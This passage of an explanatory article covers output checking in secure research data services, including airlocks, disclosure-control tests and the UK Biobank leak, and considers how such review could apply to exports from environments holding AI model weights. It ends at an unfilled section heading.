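# Manual output checking in secure research data services, and its use for reviewing exports beside model weights

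## Secure data services and environments that hold model weights

A secure data service is an organisation that lets approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as tax returns, hospital admissions or whole genomes, inside a closed computing environment. Statistical offices, health agencies and universities run these services, which are also called trusted research environments, research data centres and safe havens. Researchers cannot remove the records from the environment. When they want to take out an output, meaning any table, graph, model, text or piece of code, staff at most services inspect it first and may refuse to release it. This inspection is called output checking.

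AI companies now face a similar problem. An AI model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Outside researchers who want to study the internals of the most capable models have to work in an environment that holds the weights, and they will want to take their results with them when they finish. Somebody then has to decide which files can leave. Secure data services have been making that decision for about twenty years, though the secrets they protect are very different from model weights.

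### Inside a secure data service

Services differ in what they let researchers see. Many offer a remote desktop, where the records stay on the service's server and the researcher's own computer shows only the screen. The researcher can browse individual records from which staff have removed names and other direct identifiers. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford operates OpenSAFELY, a platform for health records where researchers instead submit code. The code runs against the records on a secure server, and the researchers look at the tables and charts it produces.

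Data holders used to send data to researchers rather than host the analysis themselves. *Trusted Research*, by HDR UK, the national body for health data research, describes this older "data release" model, in which the holder prepared a reduced dataset for each project and the research team analysed it on its own machines. The holder had to build nearly all the protection into the data before releasing them. A closed environment can give researchers much more detailed data because the data never leave it. Genomics England runs such a service for patients' genomes and medical records, and its user guide, *Importing and exporting files using the Airlock*, likens the service to a "reading library rather than a lending library". Users may not transcribe data, take screenshots or share their screens with anyone outside the approved group, and the whole institution can lose access after a breach.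 The patients agreed to take part on the understanding that researchers could take out results but no individual's data.

Secure data services do not let researchers copy out their own results, because a file named "results" may hold raw records and because even a genuine result can reveal information about a person. If a table lists average income by occupation and village, and one village has a single dentist, the table discloses that dentist's income. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, give the case of a researcher who writes that one named company accounts for almost all the variation in a dataset, and they point out that a 109-year-old man living in Brussels is recognisable without his name. Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods for finding and fixing such results, for instance by merging small groups.

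Outputs wait for inspection in an airlock, a holding area between the closed environment and the outside world. Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025) describes the one that OpenSAFELY uses. The researcher picks the files to release and explains why they are necessary and what has been done to lower the risk of disclosure. Two members of staff then review the request independently before anything is released. At Genomics England, the airlock team also controls the files and tools that researchers bring in, and it checks whether an export fits the approved project as well as whether it identifies anyone. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs* advises services to assume that anything they release could eventually become public, even if the researcher doesn't plan to publish it. This is sensible because a service cannot control a file after releasing it.

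### The Five Safes

Most of these services describe themselves using a scheme of five protections, one of which is output checking. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace the scheme to a four-part proposal that went before the board of the UK Office for National Statistics in 2003. The office had added the fifth part, safe data, by 2008, and the name "Five Safes" came later from a researcher in New Zealand. Statistical offices in Canada, Australia, Mexico and Norway now describe their data centres this way. The British government's July 2026 guidance on access to human genomic data also focuses on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*.

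Each "safe" is a question about a proposed use of data. The table pairs Desai and colleagues' wording of each question with the controls that Green and Ritchie suggest for one dataset in three situations.

| Dimension | Question | Open data on the web | Licensed download | Secure data service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use? | None | Online application | Application with human review |
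| People | Will the researchers use the data properly? | None | Licence | Compulsory training |
| Settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | None | Online guidance | Isolated environment |
| Data | Could the data themselves identify someone? | Full anonymisation | Reduced detail, such as little geography | Removal of direct identifiers only |
| Outputs | Could the results identify someone? | None | None | Staff review of all outputs |

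The table shows how the controls trade off. Open data are protected only by what is done to the data themselves, so the publisher has to remove nearly everything of interest. A secure data service leaves the data almost whole and relies on the other four controls. "Safe" here is a matter of degree, and Green and Ritchie criticise organisations that treat it as a standard to pass. One UK government body calls itself "Five Safes compliant", which they consider meaningless. Critics have called the scheme a box-ticking exercise, and Green and Ritchie reply that the fault lies with bad implementations. That seems fair, but it means an organisation can go through all five headings and still have poor controls under each. The scheme is a good way to find missing protections, but it does not measure whether the existing ones are strong enough.

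By the time a file reaches a checker, someone has approved the project, the researcher has been trained, and the isolated environment has blocked the easy ways of copying. OpenSAFELY, for example, requires an accredited course (Bennett Institute, *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*, 2023). The check deals with the risk that remains. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for data services, accepts that a service might do without output checks if it manages the risk well by other means, such as training or less detailed data. A few services check only a random sample of outputs or limit how much a researcher can take out, but nobody knows how well that works. The guide still favours checking, mainly because researchers can be reluctant to do disclosure control and make mistakes when they do.

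Desai and colleagues write that the great majority of errors by academic users are careless but honest mistakes, and that the next largest group comes from researchers who ignore rules they find inconvenient. Neither group is trying to identify anybody. Other practitioners report the same pattern, but the evidence comes from breaches that services know about, and a service is least likely to notice a researcher who deliberately hides records in an output.

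### UK Biobank's open exit

A recent case at UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, shows what can happen when the last protection is missing. From 2012 UK Biobank let approved researchers download data, with names and other identifiers removed, under a contract. It launched a closed cloud platform in 2021, and in mid-2024 it made the platform the default and marked all the data files it supplied as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their own analyses and results. In its policy and training, UK Biobank told them not to alter participants' records and pass them off as results, but no person or program checked the files for this.

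In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data were on sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace, and staff then found two more listings. An oversight committee investigated, and UK Biobank published the committee's report in June (UK Biobank, 2026). According to the report, UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people modified participant-level data and then exported them. In two cases, the hospitals concerned said that the person was not registered on the project and had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The committee warns that it had to rely heavily on what the institutions told it and had little chance to verify that information.

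So the controls on people failed, because other people got hold of registered accounts, and the control on settings covered only the files that UK Biobank itself had labelled. UK Biobank shut the platform. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, at first promised a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring in *A message to our participants*. By June the plan was stricter, and the platform would not reopen without an output checking system, which would probably be manual to begin with. *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's notice to researchers, sets out the eventual compromise, a phased reopening from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first, then manual checks would begin with limited capacity, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. The reopening was still in progress in December.

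The committee's report states that once output checks are in place, such an incident "should no longer be possible". That is too confident, because the risk depends on how often checkers miss an altered file and how well the file is disguised. Output checks also cannot remove the copies that researchers downloaded before the 2024 change, which UK Biobank now has to get them to delete.

### Why outsiders want to work beside model weights

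A model's weights are numbers set during training, often many billions of them, which the model combines with its input to compute each answer. They are ordinary data in a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, while a table of statistical results may fill a few kilobytes.

A developer that keeps the weights to itself can filter what users ask, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model, because the model runs on machines the developer controls. Someone with a stolen copy can run it elsewhere and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Leaked health records cannot be recalled either, but a careless table usually exposes a few people, and the service can tighten its rules before the next one, whereas a single complete copy of the weights gives away the entire model.

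The simplest policy would be to let no outsider near them. The trouble is that outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities before release, learn much less from a distance. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the possibilities into three levels:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
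- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inside. The evaluator may see the scores the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data.
- **White-box access** gives full access to activations and to gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the result. The evaluator can alter the model's internal states and fine-tune it towards an objective of his or her own.

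Black-box tests can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and they have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. With deeper access, an evaluator can look for signs of dishonesty in the model's activations or use fine-tuning to bring out an ability that ordinary prompts miss. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, in which dangerous abilities go undetected. They also expect evaluators with more time and context to be less likely to overstate a risk.

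White-box access in this sense does not require the developer to hand over the weights. The evaluator can work through an interface to the developer's servers or on the developer's premises. Either arrangement can serve as a weight-holding environment, a closed computing environment in which people can study a model whose weights must not leave. An export is any file or message that a researcher asks to take out of the environment, and export review is the inspection of exports before they leave. The environment closely resembles a secure data service, including in that the results are derived from the material being protected. Researchers have used a model's output probabilities to work out details of its architecture, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients might help someone recover parts of the weights.

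At the start of 2026, outsiders had little of this access. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often got only black-box access, and had days with a model when they needed weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two of the best-known evaluators, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Companies that give more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms few people see. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the lowest. They write that the top two levels are not yet technically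 or organisationally feasible. Apart from some pilots, then, export review beside the weights of a leading model is still being designed.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage the security risks with methods from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, personnel screening, temporary accounts, escorts and logs of what each visitor did. In Five Safes terms, nearly all of these are controls on people and settings. Controls on the data itself are harder to apply to model weights. A data service can delete names and still have a dataset worth studying, but a developer who removes part of the weights changes the model being studied. The nearest equivalent is to give the evaluator grey-box instead of white-box access, which withholds some of what the evaluator wanted to examine. Because there are fewer ways to protect the weights themselves, security depends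 more on checking what evaluators take out.

### Enclaves and attestation

Hardware could provide some of the protection. A hardware enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in isolated, encrypted memory, so that even the machine's owner or administrator should not be able to read that memory. Attestation lets a distant party check which program the enclave is running before sending it anything secret. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the distant party verifies the signature. A developer could encrypt its weights and release the key only to an enclave running a program that the developer and evaluator have agreed on. The evaluator could hide its tests from the developer in the same way.

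The technique still has practical drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient on large computations. Attestation also establishes only which program is running, a limit that faster chips would not remove. If that program lets a researcher write a file and send it out, attestation does not show that the file is harmless, so someone still has to judge it.

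In a secure data service, a trained member of staff checks tables before release for entries that could identify someone, such as the only dentist in a village. In an environment that holds model weights, the same person would have to check columns of activations, and the secret to protect would be a file of perhaps two terabytes in which no single number means anything to a reader. These differences raise the question of whether manual output checking can protect weights as it protects records.

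## Checking a research output from request to release

Whether output checking could protect model weights depends on what checkers do with a file, which is easiest to see by following one request. Suppose a researcher has used OpenSAFELY to study hospital readmissions and now wants to take out some tables and a graph. OpenSAFELY publishes its rules for every stage. The Honest Broker Service, which holds health and social care records in Northern Ireland, does much the same in its *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026). The two services disagree on several points, where anyone setting up a new service will have to choose an approach.

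### Preparing the request

The researcher makes the first check herself. OpenSAFELY expects her to remove every count of seven or fewer and round the rest (*Review process for release requests*). She then groups the files and describes each group. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* lists what she has to cover, including what each variable means, how many people the output is based on, which disclosure controls she has applied and which other tables someone could combine with it. The checkers depend on her description because they have no direct access to the raw data, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). Staff at the Honest Broker Service reject outputs that break the disclosure rules or are hard to understand.

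Some services want to see only the statistics, while others want something close to the finished paper. Green and colleagues recommend statistics. Checkers have less to read, and researchers can show early results to co-authors or at a conference before writing the paper. But researchers often leave out information the checker needs, and they tend to come back with revised versions of the same tables. A full paper supplies context and should contain only the results needed for its argument, but it often omits the unweighted counts checkers want, and someone has to read all the text. A statistics-only check also misses whatever the researcher writes afterwards, so a checker might never see a remark about a single dominant company, like the one Desai and colleagues warn about.

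Services also restrict file formats, because a file can contain more than it displays.

| Type of file | OpenSAFELY | Honest Broker Service |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | CSV (plain text), up to 5,000 rows | CSV, Excel and files from several statistical packages |
| Graphs | JPEG, PNG or SVG, with the underlying counts | Fixed picture with no data attached, with the underlying counts |
| JSON (structured text) | Allowed if the labels are clear | Refused |
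| Log files | Error logs, in exceptional cases | Accepted |

A graph's file format affects how much data it reveals. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), from a British project on semi-automatic checking, points out that an SVG file contains the exact values plotted. A low-resolution picture reveals much less. OpenSAFELY allows SVG, but it also requires the counts behind every figure, so a checker should have seen the exact values anyway. Both services would rather release the counts and let the researcher draw the graph outside, because a table of counts is easier to check and the researcher can then relabel an axis without making a new request.

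Spreadsheets can contain hidden data. In the checklist in the Honest Broker Service's *HBS Researcher Output Checking Guidelines* (2025), the researcher confirms that there are no hidden columns or tabs. Under the 2026 procedures, staff investigate hidden tabs, text in the background colour and data at the far edge of a worksheet as possible breaches. A deliberate attempt to hide data leads to sanctions against the researcher and possibly the institution. The service also refuses formats that its staff cannot fully check. OpenSAFELY limits files to 16 MB and considers larger ones unlikely to be suitable for release.

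Log files are hard to check because they record everything a program printed, including intermediate results that nobody has prepared for release. Green and colleagues advise services to refuse unrestricted logs and to ask for the code and the wanted results separately. At OpenSAFELY, a researcher who needs a colleague's help with an error log must first delete all the data that the colleague doesn't need. Notebooks are harder still because they put results into the same document as the code, and services haven't settled on how to handle them. One service treats a notebook as code, so the researcher submits it without results, and it must run and generate the requested outputs. Green and colleagues provisionally recommend this, and they consider one checker enough for code. That is reasonable if the danger is a patient's details left in a comment by mistake, but less so if somebody wanted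 to hide data in a script.

### The two reviews

OpenSAFELY's *Workflow and permissions* describes a system of turns, in which the researcher cannot change a submitted request while the checkers have it. The first checker's review moves the request to "partially reviewed" and the second's moves it to "reviewed". The checkers then consolidate their reviews and release the files, return the request or reject it. If the researcher updates a file, Airlock resets that file's reviews, so she cannot get one table approved and then swap in another. Airlock also enforces the number of reviews and prevents checkers who are themselves researchers from reviewing their own requests, according to OpenSAFELY's *About Airlock*.

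Services differ on whether the second checker should review a request independently of the first. Green and colleagues favour a sequential check, in which the second person looks only at what the first has passed. This saves work, but they acknowledge that the second checker may be overconfident about a file that someone has already approved. OpenSAFELY keeps the reviews independent, though since March 2025 its checkers have been able to return a request early without completing both reviews (OpenSAFELY, 2025). OpenSAFELY's arrangement seems better, because a badly prepared request takes up at most one full review and nothing is released until two people have judged it independently.

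According to Genomics England's *How we process your application to import and export data*, an airlock team decides some requests on its own and refers the others to a six-person committee, at least two of whom must approve.

Ritchie sets out the order of the checkers' questions in a flow chart called the "Decision Tree of Doom". Checkers first ask whether they understand the output. If they don't because the researcher has left something out, they reject the output and ideally explain what is missing. If they lack the knowledge themselves, they ask a colleague or the researcher, or consult a handbook. They then compare the output with the rules and release it if it meets them. Services that allow exceptions may still release an output that breaks a rule.

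### What the checkers look for

The simplest problem is a low count. Lowthian and Ritchie (2017), in *Ensuring the confidentiality of statistical outputs from the ADRN*, give an example table of men's health by ethnic group, which includes these two rows:

| Ethnic group | Good | Fair | Bad | Very bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

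Anyone who knows the man in the "other" group learns that his health is very bad. With a count of two, either person may be able to work out something about the other. Three is therefore the lowest threshold with a clear statistical justification, and it assumes that people in the same cell do not pool what they know. Most services set a higher threshold to leave a margin for error. The Honest Broker Service requires at least 10, which is also the default at the Office for National Statistics' research service.

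Large numbers do not prevent class disclosure, which happens when everyone in a group shares a trait. Two more rows from the same table show it:

| Ethnic group | Good | Fair | Bad | Very bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Asian | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

All the black men are in fair health, so a reader who knows that a man belongs to this group also learns his health. This would be true even if the group had 500 men. In the second row, the one Asian man in good health can work out that all the other Asian men are in bad health.

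A zero in a table can be a warning sign, but many zeros are harmless. The Honest Broker Service allows only "structural" zeros, those that could not have been anything else, such as the number of Covid-19 vaccinations in 2018, before there was a vaccine. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) normally allows zeros, with exceptions such as attainment data on children in care. The Honest Broker Service's stricter rule protects more people but also blocks many harmless tables.

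Whether a reader could learn anything from the table depends on what they already know. Lowthian and Ritchie imagine that a John Smith writes to his local paper to say he was one of the black men surveyed. If the survey had only five black male participants, the table reveals his health. If it had 15, and the table covers only the five who gave usable income information, it probably doesn't, because nobody can be sure he is one of those five.

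A dominant contributor is harder to spot. Lowthian and Ritchie's example is a published total for the turnover of four paper firms in one area:

| Firm | Turnover (£1,000s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| Published total | 98 |

Firm 2 can subtract its own turnover from the total, which leaves 53, about 10% above Firm 1's true figure. A standard test measures this error by adding up every contribution except the two largest and dividing by the largest. Here that gives (3 + 2) / 48, or about 10%. Lowthian and Ritchie suggest a minimum of 5% for data that are not very sensitive, 15% for moderately sensitive data and 25% for very sensitive data, so this total would pass only if the data were not very sensitive.

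Another test limits the combined share of the largest few contributors, and it can give a different result. Ritchie lists 20 values that pass the first test at 10%, although the two largest make up more than 90% of the total. Checkers often cannot run either test because they see only the total. Ritchie advises them not to spend much time on dominance unless the group is small and recognisable, and its largest members are easy to identify and far bigger than the rest.

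An implied complement is a figure that the researcher left out but that readers can calculate. Suppose the readmissions study includes the first three columns of this table:

| Ward | Patients | Took their medicine | Implied: did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95% | 3 |

If an output says that 95% of 60 patients took their medicine, readers can work out that three did not. In any group of up to 100 people, a whole-number percentage reveals the exact count. Readers can also work out a hidden cell from the total. If a table shows 29 college graduates, 21 of them men, they can subtract to find that eight are women, even if that cell is hidden. The Department for Education therefore tells researchers to recalculate the total from the cells that remain. For data on children in need or in care, researchers may also have to hide the next smallest cell.

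Differencing uses two outputs, each of which would be harmless alone. Suppose the researcher releases a table for all her patients and later a second one that leaves out those over 90:

| Output | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| First table: all patients | 112 | 41 |
| Second table: patients aged 90 or under | 109 | 38 |
| Difference: patients over 90 | 3 | 3 |

Every published count is well above the threshold, but subtraction reveals a group of three, all of whom went back to hospital. The same thing can happen with averages. In Ritchie's example, mean earnings in a village of 16 people are £49,125, and they fall to £32,400 when the researcher leaves out the highest earner. Multiplying each mean by the number of people it covers and subtracting gives that person's earnings, £300,000.

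Rounding to the nearest 5 would protect the readmissions tables, since both would show 40 out of 110. OpenSAFELY suggests such rounding partly because differencing can happen by accident. If a researcher reruns an analysis soon afterwards, a few patients may have moved, or doctors may have added codes to old records, and the new totals will differ slightly from the released ones.

Both services leave most of the work of spotting overlapping tables to the researcher, who has to compare her tables or describe how they are related. Ritchie advises checkers not to look through earlier releases unless they suspect nearly identical outputs. He thinks differencing between separate projects is unlikely because researchers select and present their data in so many ways, but he reports very little evidence either way. Protection against differencing therefore depends heavily on the researcher's memory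 and on the margin that rounding and high thresholds provide.

### Safe statistics and statbarns

Checking every number for all these problems would take far too long. Ritchie therefore divides statistics by their mathematical form into safe ones, which carry no meaningful risk whatever the data, and unsafe ones, which a checker has to examine case by case.

A regression coefficient is usually safe to release. A regression estimates how an outcome such as wages varies with characteristics such as age, and each coefficient depends on all the observations. Readers cannot work out one person's wage from a coefficient, and comparing two regressions doesn't isolate a person either.

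There are two exceptions. If a model has almost as many coefficients as observations, it is close to an exact equation, and someone who knew a person's other characteristics could calculate the outcome. Checkers therefore look at the residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. The Honest Broker Service wants more than 10. The other exception is a saturated model, where all the explanatory variables are categories and the model includes every combination of them. This is really a table of averages. The simplest case is

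wage = a + b × male,

where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women. The estimate of a is the women's average wage, and a + b is the men's. If there is only one man in the data, a + b is his wage. The vast majority of candidates in one output-checking exam missed a saturated model, according to Ritchie, though he considers a harmful one very unlikely in genuine research.

A scatter plot is unsafe because it usually has one dot per person. A plot of wages against age, written out as a table of counts, would consist mostly of zeros and ones. The Honest Broker Service requires each point on a graph to stand for at least 10 people, which rules out most scatter plots.

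However, "unsafe" only means that a checker has to review the output. Ritchie gives the example of a scatter plot of hourly wages by age, with one 45-year-old far above the rest, which he would release. He starts by assuming that the graph is harmless, then looks for a plausible chain of events that would identify this person. For instance, a friend might know that she took part and search for her, but Ritchie considers this highly unlikely. If checkers refused release until nobody could think of a risk, the discussion would never end, because somebody can always think of another one.

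The SACRO guide extends this approach to the whole range of statistics. Its look-up table covers about 110 of them, too many for anyone to remember a separate rule for each. The SACRO team sorted them into 14 classes called "statbarns", short for "statistical barns", after the way a farmer puts cows in the cowshed and chickens in the henhouse. Statistics belong in the same statbarn if they have the same mathematical form, the same risks and the same remedies. Six of the classes are:

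| Statbarn | Examples | Status | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Counts, histograms, scatter plots | Unsafe | Low counts, zeros, complements, differencing |
| Linear aggregations | Means, totals | Unsafe | Low counts, dominance, differencing |
| End points | Maximum, minimum | Unsafe | Whether the value is informative about people |
| Calculated ratios | Odds ratios | Unsafe | The table of counts behind the ratio |
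| Correlation coefficients | Regression coefficients | Safe | Degrees of freedom, saturation |
| Hypothesis tests | t-test, chi-square | Safe | Degrees of freedom |

A checker who meets an unfamiliar statistic now only has to decide which class it belongs to. This saves a lot of work, because the two safe classes in the table account for 77 of the listed statistics. It also makes checking software easier to write. But the theory is still incomplete. In the October 2023 version, Ritchie marks seven of the 14 classes as provisional, and nobody had yet done the basic analysis for two others. Trained machine-learning models need separate treatment.

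Output checking also assumes an honest researcher, which is a more serious limitation, at least for anyone who wants to use the method beside model weights. Ritchie says that output checking does not allow for deliberate falsification, partly because checkers probably couldn't detect it. He recognises that a researcher could design a regression to smuggle out one particular value, but sees no point in it when she can already see all the data. That reasoning holds if she only wants to know the value, but not if she wants to take away a whole file, as the people behind the UK Biobank listings apparently did. Green and colleagues also assume that researchers do not hide information in output files, and consider the evidence for this good. The Honest Broker Service is more cautious in its rules on hidden data.

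### The decision

Checkers at OpenSAFELY mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. The Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* explains that "approved subject to change" means the type of output is acceptable, but the researcher has to fix a disclosure problem and resubmit. Checkers reject outputs that the platform does not allow at all, such as results for individual medical practices. Green and colleagues advise services to let checkers approve part of a request but not require them to, because researchers would then start using them as editors.

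According to OpenSAFELY, the most common reasons for rejection are unrounded counts (about 30%), missing context (25%), low counts that the researcher failed to remove properly (20%), and missing underlying data and unsupported file types (about 10% each). So nearly half of rejections come from how the researcher prepared the request, before anyone judges the numbers.

Mistakes in rounding are often subtle. Many researchers round the counts they report but calculate percentages from the original counts. In the readmissions example, 40 out of 110 is safe on its own. If the second table also gives the readmission rate as 34.86%, only 38 out of 109 fits both the percentage and the rounded counts, so rounding no longer prevents differencing.

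The service then records the decision, so that it can answer complaints and review its own work. Green and colleagues recommend recording every decision but not every conversation, since a phone call often settles a question faster than a string of emails. According to the Bennett Institute, OpenSAFELY tracks each request on GitHub, a website for software projects. Since March 2025, researchers who resubmit a request have had to explain how they dealt with the checkers' comments.

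Some services check outputs twice, once when results leave the environment and again before publication. The first check was meant to be quick so that researchers could discuss their results, while the second protected the public. This made sense when researchers had to travel to a secure room. Green and colleagues now recommend a single check, because services have tightened the first so much that the second repeats the same work. The Office for National Statistics replaced its three levels of clearance with one in 2024, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). The Honest Broker Service still reviews final outputs separately from those that leave its safe haven.

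A service that uses a single check needs other ways to limit requests for unfinished results. Green and colleagues suggest letting members of a project share their screens. OpenSAFELY forbids this and asks researchers to request mainly final results, plus a few they need to discuss with outside collaborators. After release, the researcher can no longer withdraw a file through Airlock, and anyone who needs to recall one has to follow the procedure for reporting a data breach.

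## Choosing between fixed rules and principles with exceptions

Most secure data services set a minimum count for the cells of a table, but they disagree about whether a researcher with a good reason can release a smaller count. Rules-based checking applies such limits as fixed yes-or-no tests, with no exceptions. Principles-based checking uses the same tests as strict rules of thumb, which the researcher and the checker can agree to relax or tighten for stated reasons.

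Alves and Ritchie (2020), in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, describe a third regime, ad hoc checking, in which the written rules are fixed but staff sometimes bend them. They cite an informal poll of 12 research data centres that split evenly between rules-based and principles-based services. But they think almost all the rules-based services are really ad hoc, so services that never bend their rules may be rare.

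### One table under three regimes

Alves and Ritchie invented this table, which sorts people by diabetes diagnosis and by whether they carry a genetic marker:

| Group | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Men, diagnosed | 18 | 2 |
| Men, not diagnosed | 72 | 684 |
| Women, diagnosed | 21 | 5 |
| Women, not diagnosed | 64 | 502 |

Suppose a rules-based service requires at least three people in every cell. Only two diagnosed men lack the marker, so the checker refuses the table, even if nobody could identify the two men or they are the study's most interesting finding. The researcher can combine the sexes, which gives 39 diagnosed people with the marker and 7 without. The service will release that version, but it no longer shows whether men and women differ.

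A principles-based service would probably start with a higher threshold, since 10 is common in such services. Now two cells fail, because only five diagnosed women lack the marker. The researcher can accept this and merge the cells, or she can make an exception request. Alves and Ritchie set three conditions for granting one, and she has to meet them all:

- **The output is safe.** She might argue that the data come from a small national sample and that nobody outside the study knows who took part.
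- **The detail matters to her research.** If the paper is about people who develop diabetes without the marker, it probably does.
- **She rarely asks.** A researcher who wants an exception every week is using the procedure to avoid the rule.

Only the first condition protects the patients. The other two keep checkers from spending time arguing about tables the researcher could do without. Services deliberately leave "important" and "rare" undefined, and the researcher and checker settle what they mean case by case. This works only if researchers have had some training in what the checkers are worried about.

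The checker can also be stricter than the rule of thumb. If the data are very sensitive and the patients are easy to recognise, she can ask for more than 10 people in each cell. She can even refuse an output that meets the threshold. Suppose the researcher drops the table and reports that 90% of the 20 diagnosed men carry the marker. The group is large enough, but readers can work out that two men don't carry it. A rules-based checker whose only rule is the threshold would have to release this sentence after refusing the table.

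At an ad hoc service, the handbook has the same threshold of three and doesn't mention exceptions. The researcher phones a checker who knows her work, and the checker releases the table. A month later, the service refuses a new researcher's request for a similar table. Alves and Ritchie argue that this regime has the main weaknesses of the other two. Checkers still have no authority to block a harmful output that meets the rules. Every checker also needs the skill to handle arguments about exceptions, since any request might lead to one, although official policy implies that they don't need it.

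### Why a rule with exceptions can be stricter

The main argument for the principles-based approach is that a fixed threshold has to both protect people, which calls for a high number, and let useful results through, which calls for a low one. Whatever number the service picks will block some harmless tables and may release some harmful ones. If researchers can ask for exceptions, the threshold only has to protect people, so the service can set it high. Alves and Ritchie conclude that principles-based checking is both safer and more useful.

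A natural reply is that the service should write better rules. Ritchie (2011), in *Statistical disclosure detection and control in a research environment*, tries this with a 17-word rule that every cell in a released table must rest on at least five observations. He then adds words to deal with one difficulty after another:

| Difficulty | Words added |
|---|---|
| Readers can't recover a firm's survey answers from a ratio such as productivity per employee | "unless the data has been transformed" |
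| Growth in turnover per employee may still be commercially sensitive | "and the resulting information does not breach confidentiality" |
| The firm's published accounts may already reveal much the same thing | "by providing information which is not available from public sources" |
| Information can be public but hard to find | "easily", before "available" |
| Five employees in a cell may all work for one company | "of the relevant disclosure control unit", after "observations" |

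The rule is now nearly 50 words long, but a checker still can't apply it mechanically, because someone has to decide what "easily available" means. Ritchie points out that the rule is also circular, because the only test of whether the data have been "transformed" enough is whether the result is safe. He compares writing rules for research outputs to designing a zoo without knowing whether the animals will be birds, fish or insects. A statistical office that publishes the same tables every year can write precise rules for them, but it can't predict what researchers will produce.

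Ritchie's alternative is a "soft" rule. Cells with at least five units are normally acceptable, but the researcher can argue for fewer, and the service can demand more if the data vary too little or point to a small number of people or firms. At about 60 words, his version is longer than the rule he rejects, but it openly gives the decision to a person and makes clear who has to prove what.

The argument about two jobs is good, but it doesn't prove that principles-based services are stricter in practice. Hawes and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance*, warn that people often confuse the features of a protection system with separate decisions about how to apply it. The level of a threshold is one such decision. A rules-based service can also choose a threshold of 10 if it is willing to block some harmless tables. Exceptions let researchers release more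 of those tables, which makes the threshold easier for the service to keep.

### Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens

If every request could lead to a negotiation, checking would be very slow. To avoid this, Alves and Ritchie sort requests by how much judgement they need. They borrow their terms from manufacturing, where planners separate routine orders from unusual ones.

| Class | Share of requests | Examples | Skill the checker needs |
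|---|---|---|---|
| Runners | 80–90% | Small tables above the threshold, regression coefficients | Recognising types of output and following rules |
| Repeaters | 10–20% | Graphs, large or linked tables, exception requests for low counts | Good knowledge of the data and a practical sense of disclosure risk |
| Strangers | 1–2% | A statistic that is new to the service | Enough statistical skill to judge it and write a new guideline |
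| Aliens | Not given | A dataset the researcher has built, interview quotations, video | Understanding what the service is for |

The shares are estimates from the authors' own experience, but they are useful for planning because they suggest that a service needs only a few people with advanced statistical skills. Someone with little training can handle most requests, and can move on to repeaters after getting to know the data.

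The researcher has some control over which class her output falls into. If she submits the diabetes table without comment, it is a runner, and a junior checker refuses it because of the cell of two. If she adds an exception request, the table becomes a repeater, and someone more experienced has to consider her reasons. Services that use this scheme tell researchers during training that runners get a faster answer, which gives researchers a reason to merge small cells themselves and save exception requests for the results they care about.

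Ideally, a type of output is a "stranger" only the first time it appears. When somebody first submits a heat map, an experienced checker decides whether to release it and how colleagues should treat the next one. Alves and Ritchie would class heat maps as runners and box-and-whisker plots as repeaters. A familiar statistic can also be a stranger if it is requested in an unusual form, as when one project asked for a very large number of intersecting tables. The checker may have to discuss such a request with the researcher, which takes tact as well as statistical knowledge.

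With aliens, the service has to decide whether it should release this kind of output at all. In Alves and Ritchie's comparison with a bank, the alien is a customer who wants to open an account for a household pet. A request to take out a linked dataset is similar, since the service exists to keep individual records inside. Checking the dataset cell by cell would not settle whether to release it. A manager might instead refuse the request or build a separate area where researchers can link data safely.

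### The case for fixed rules

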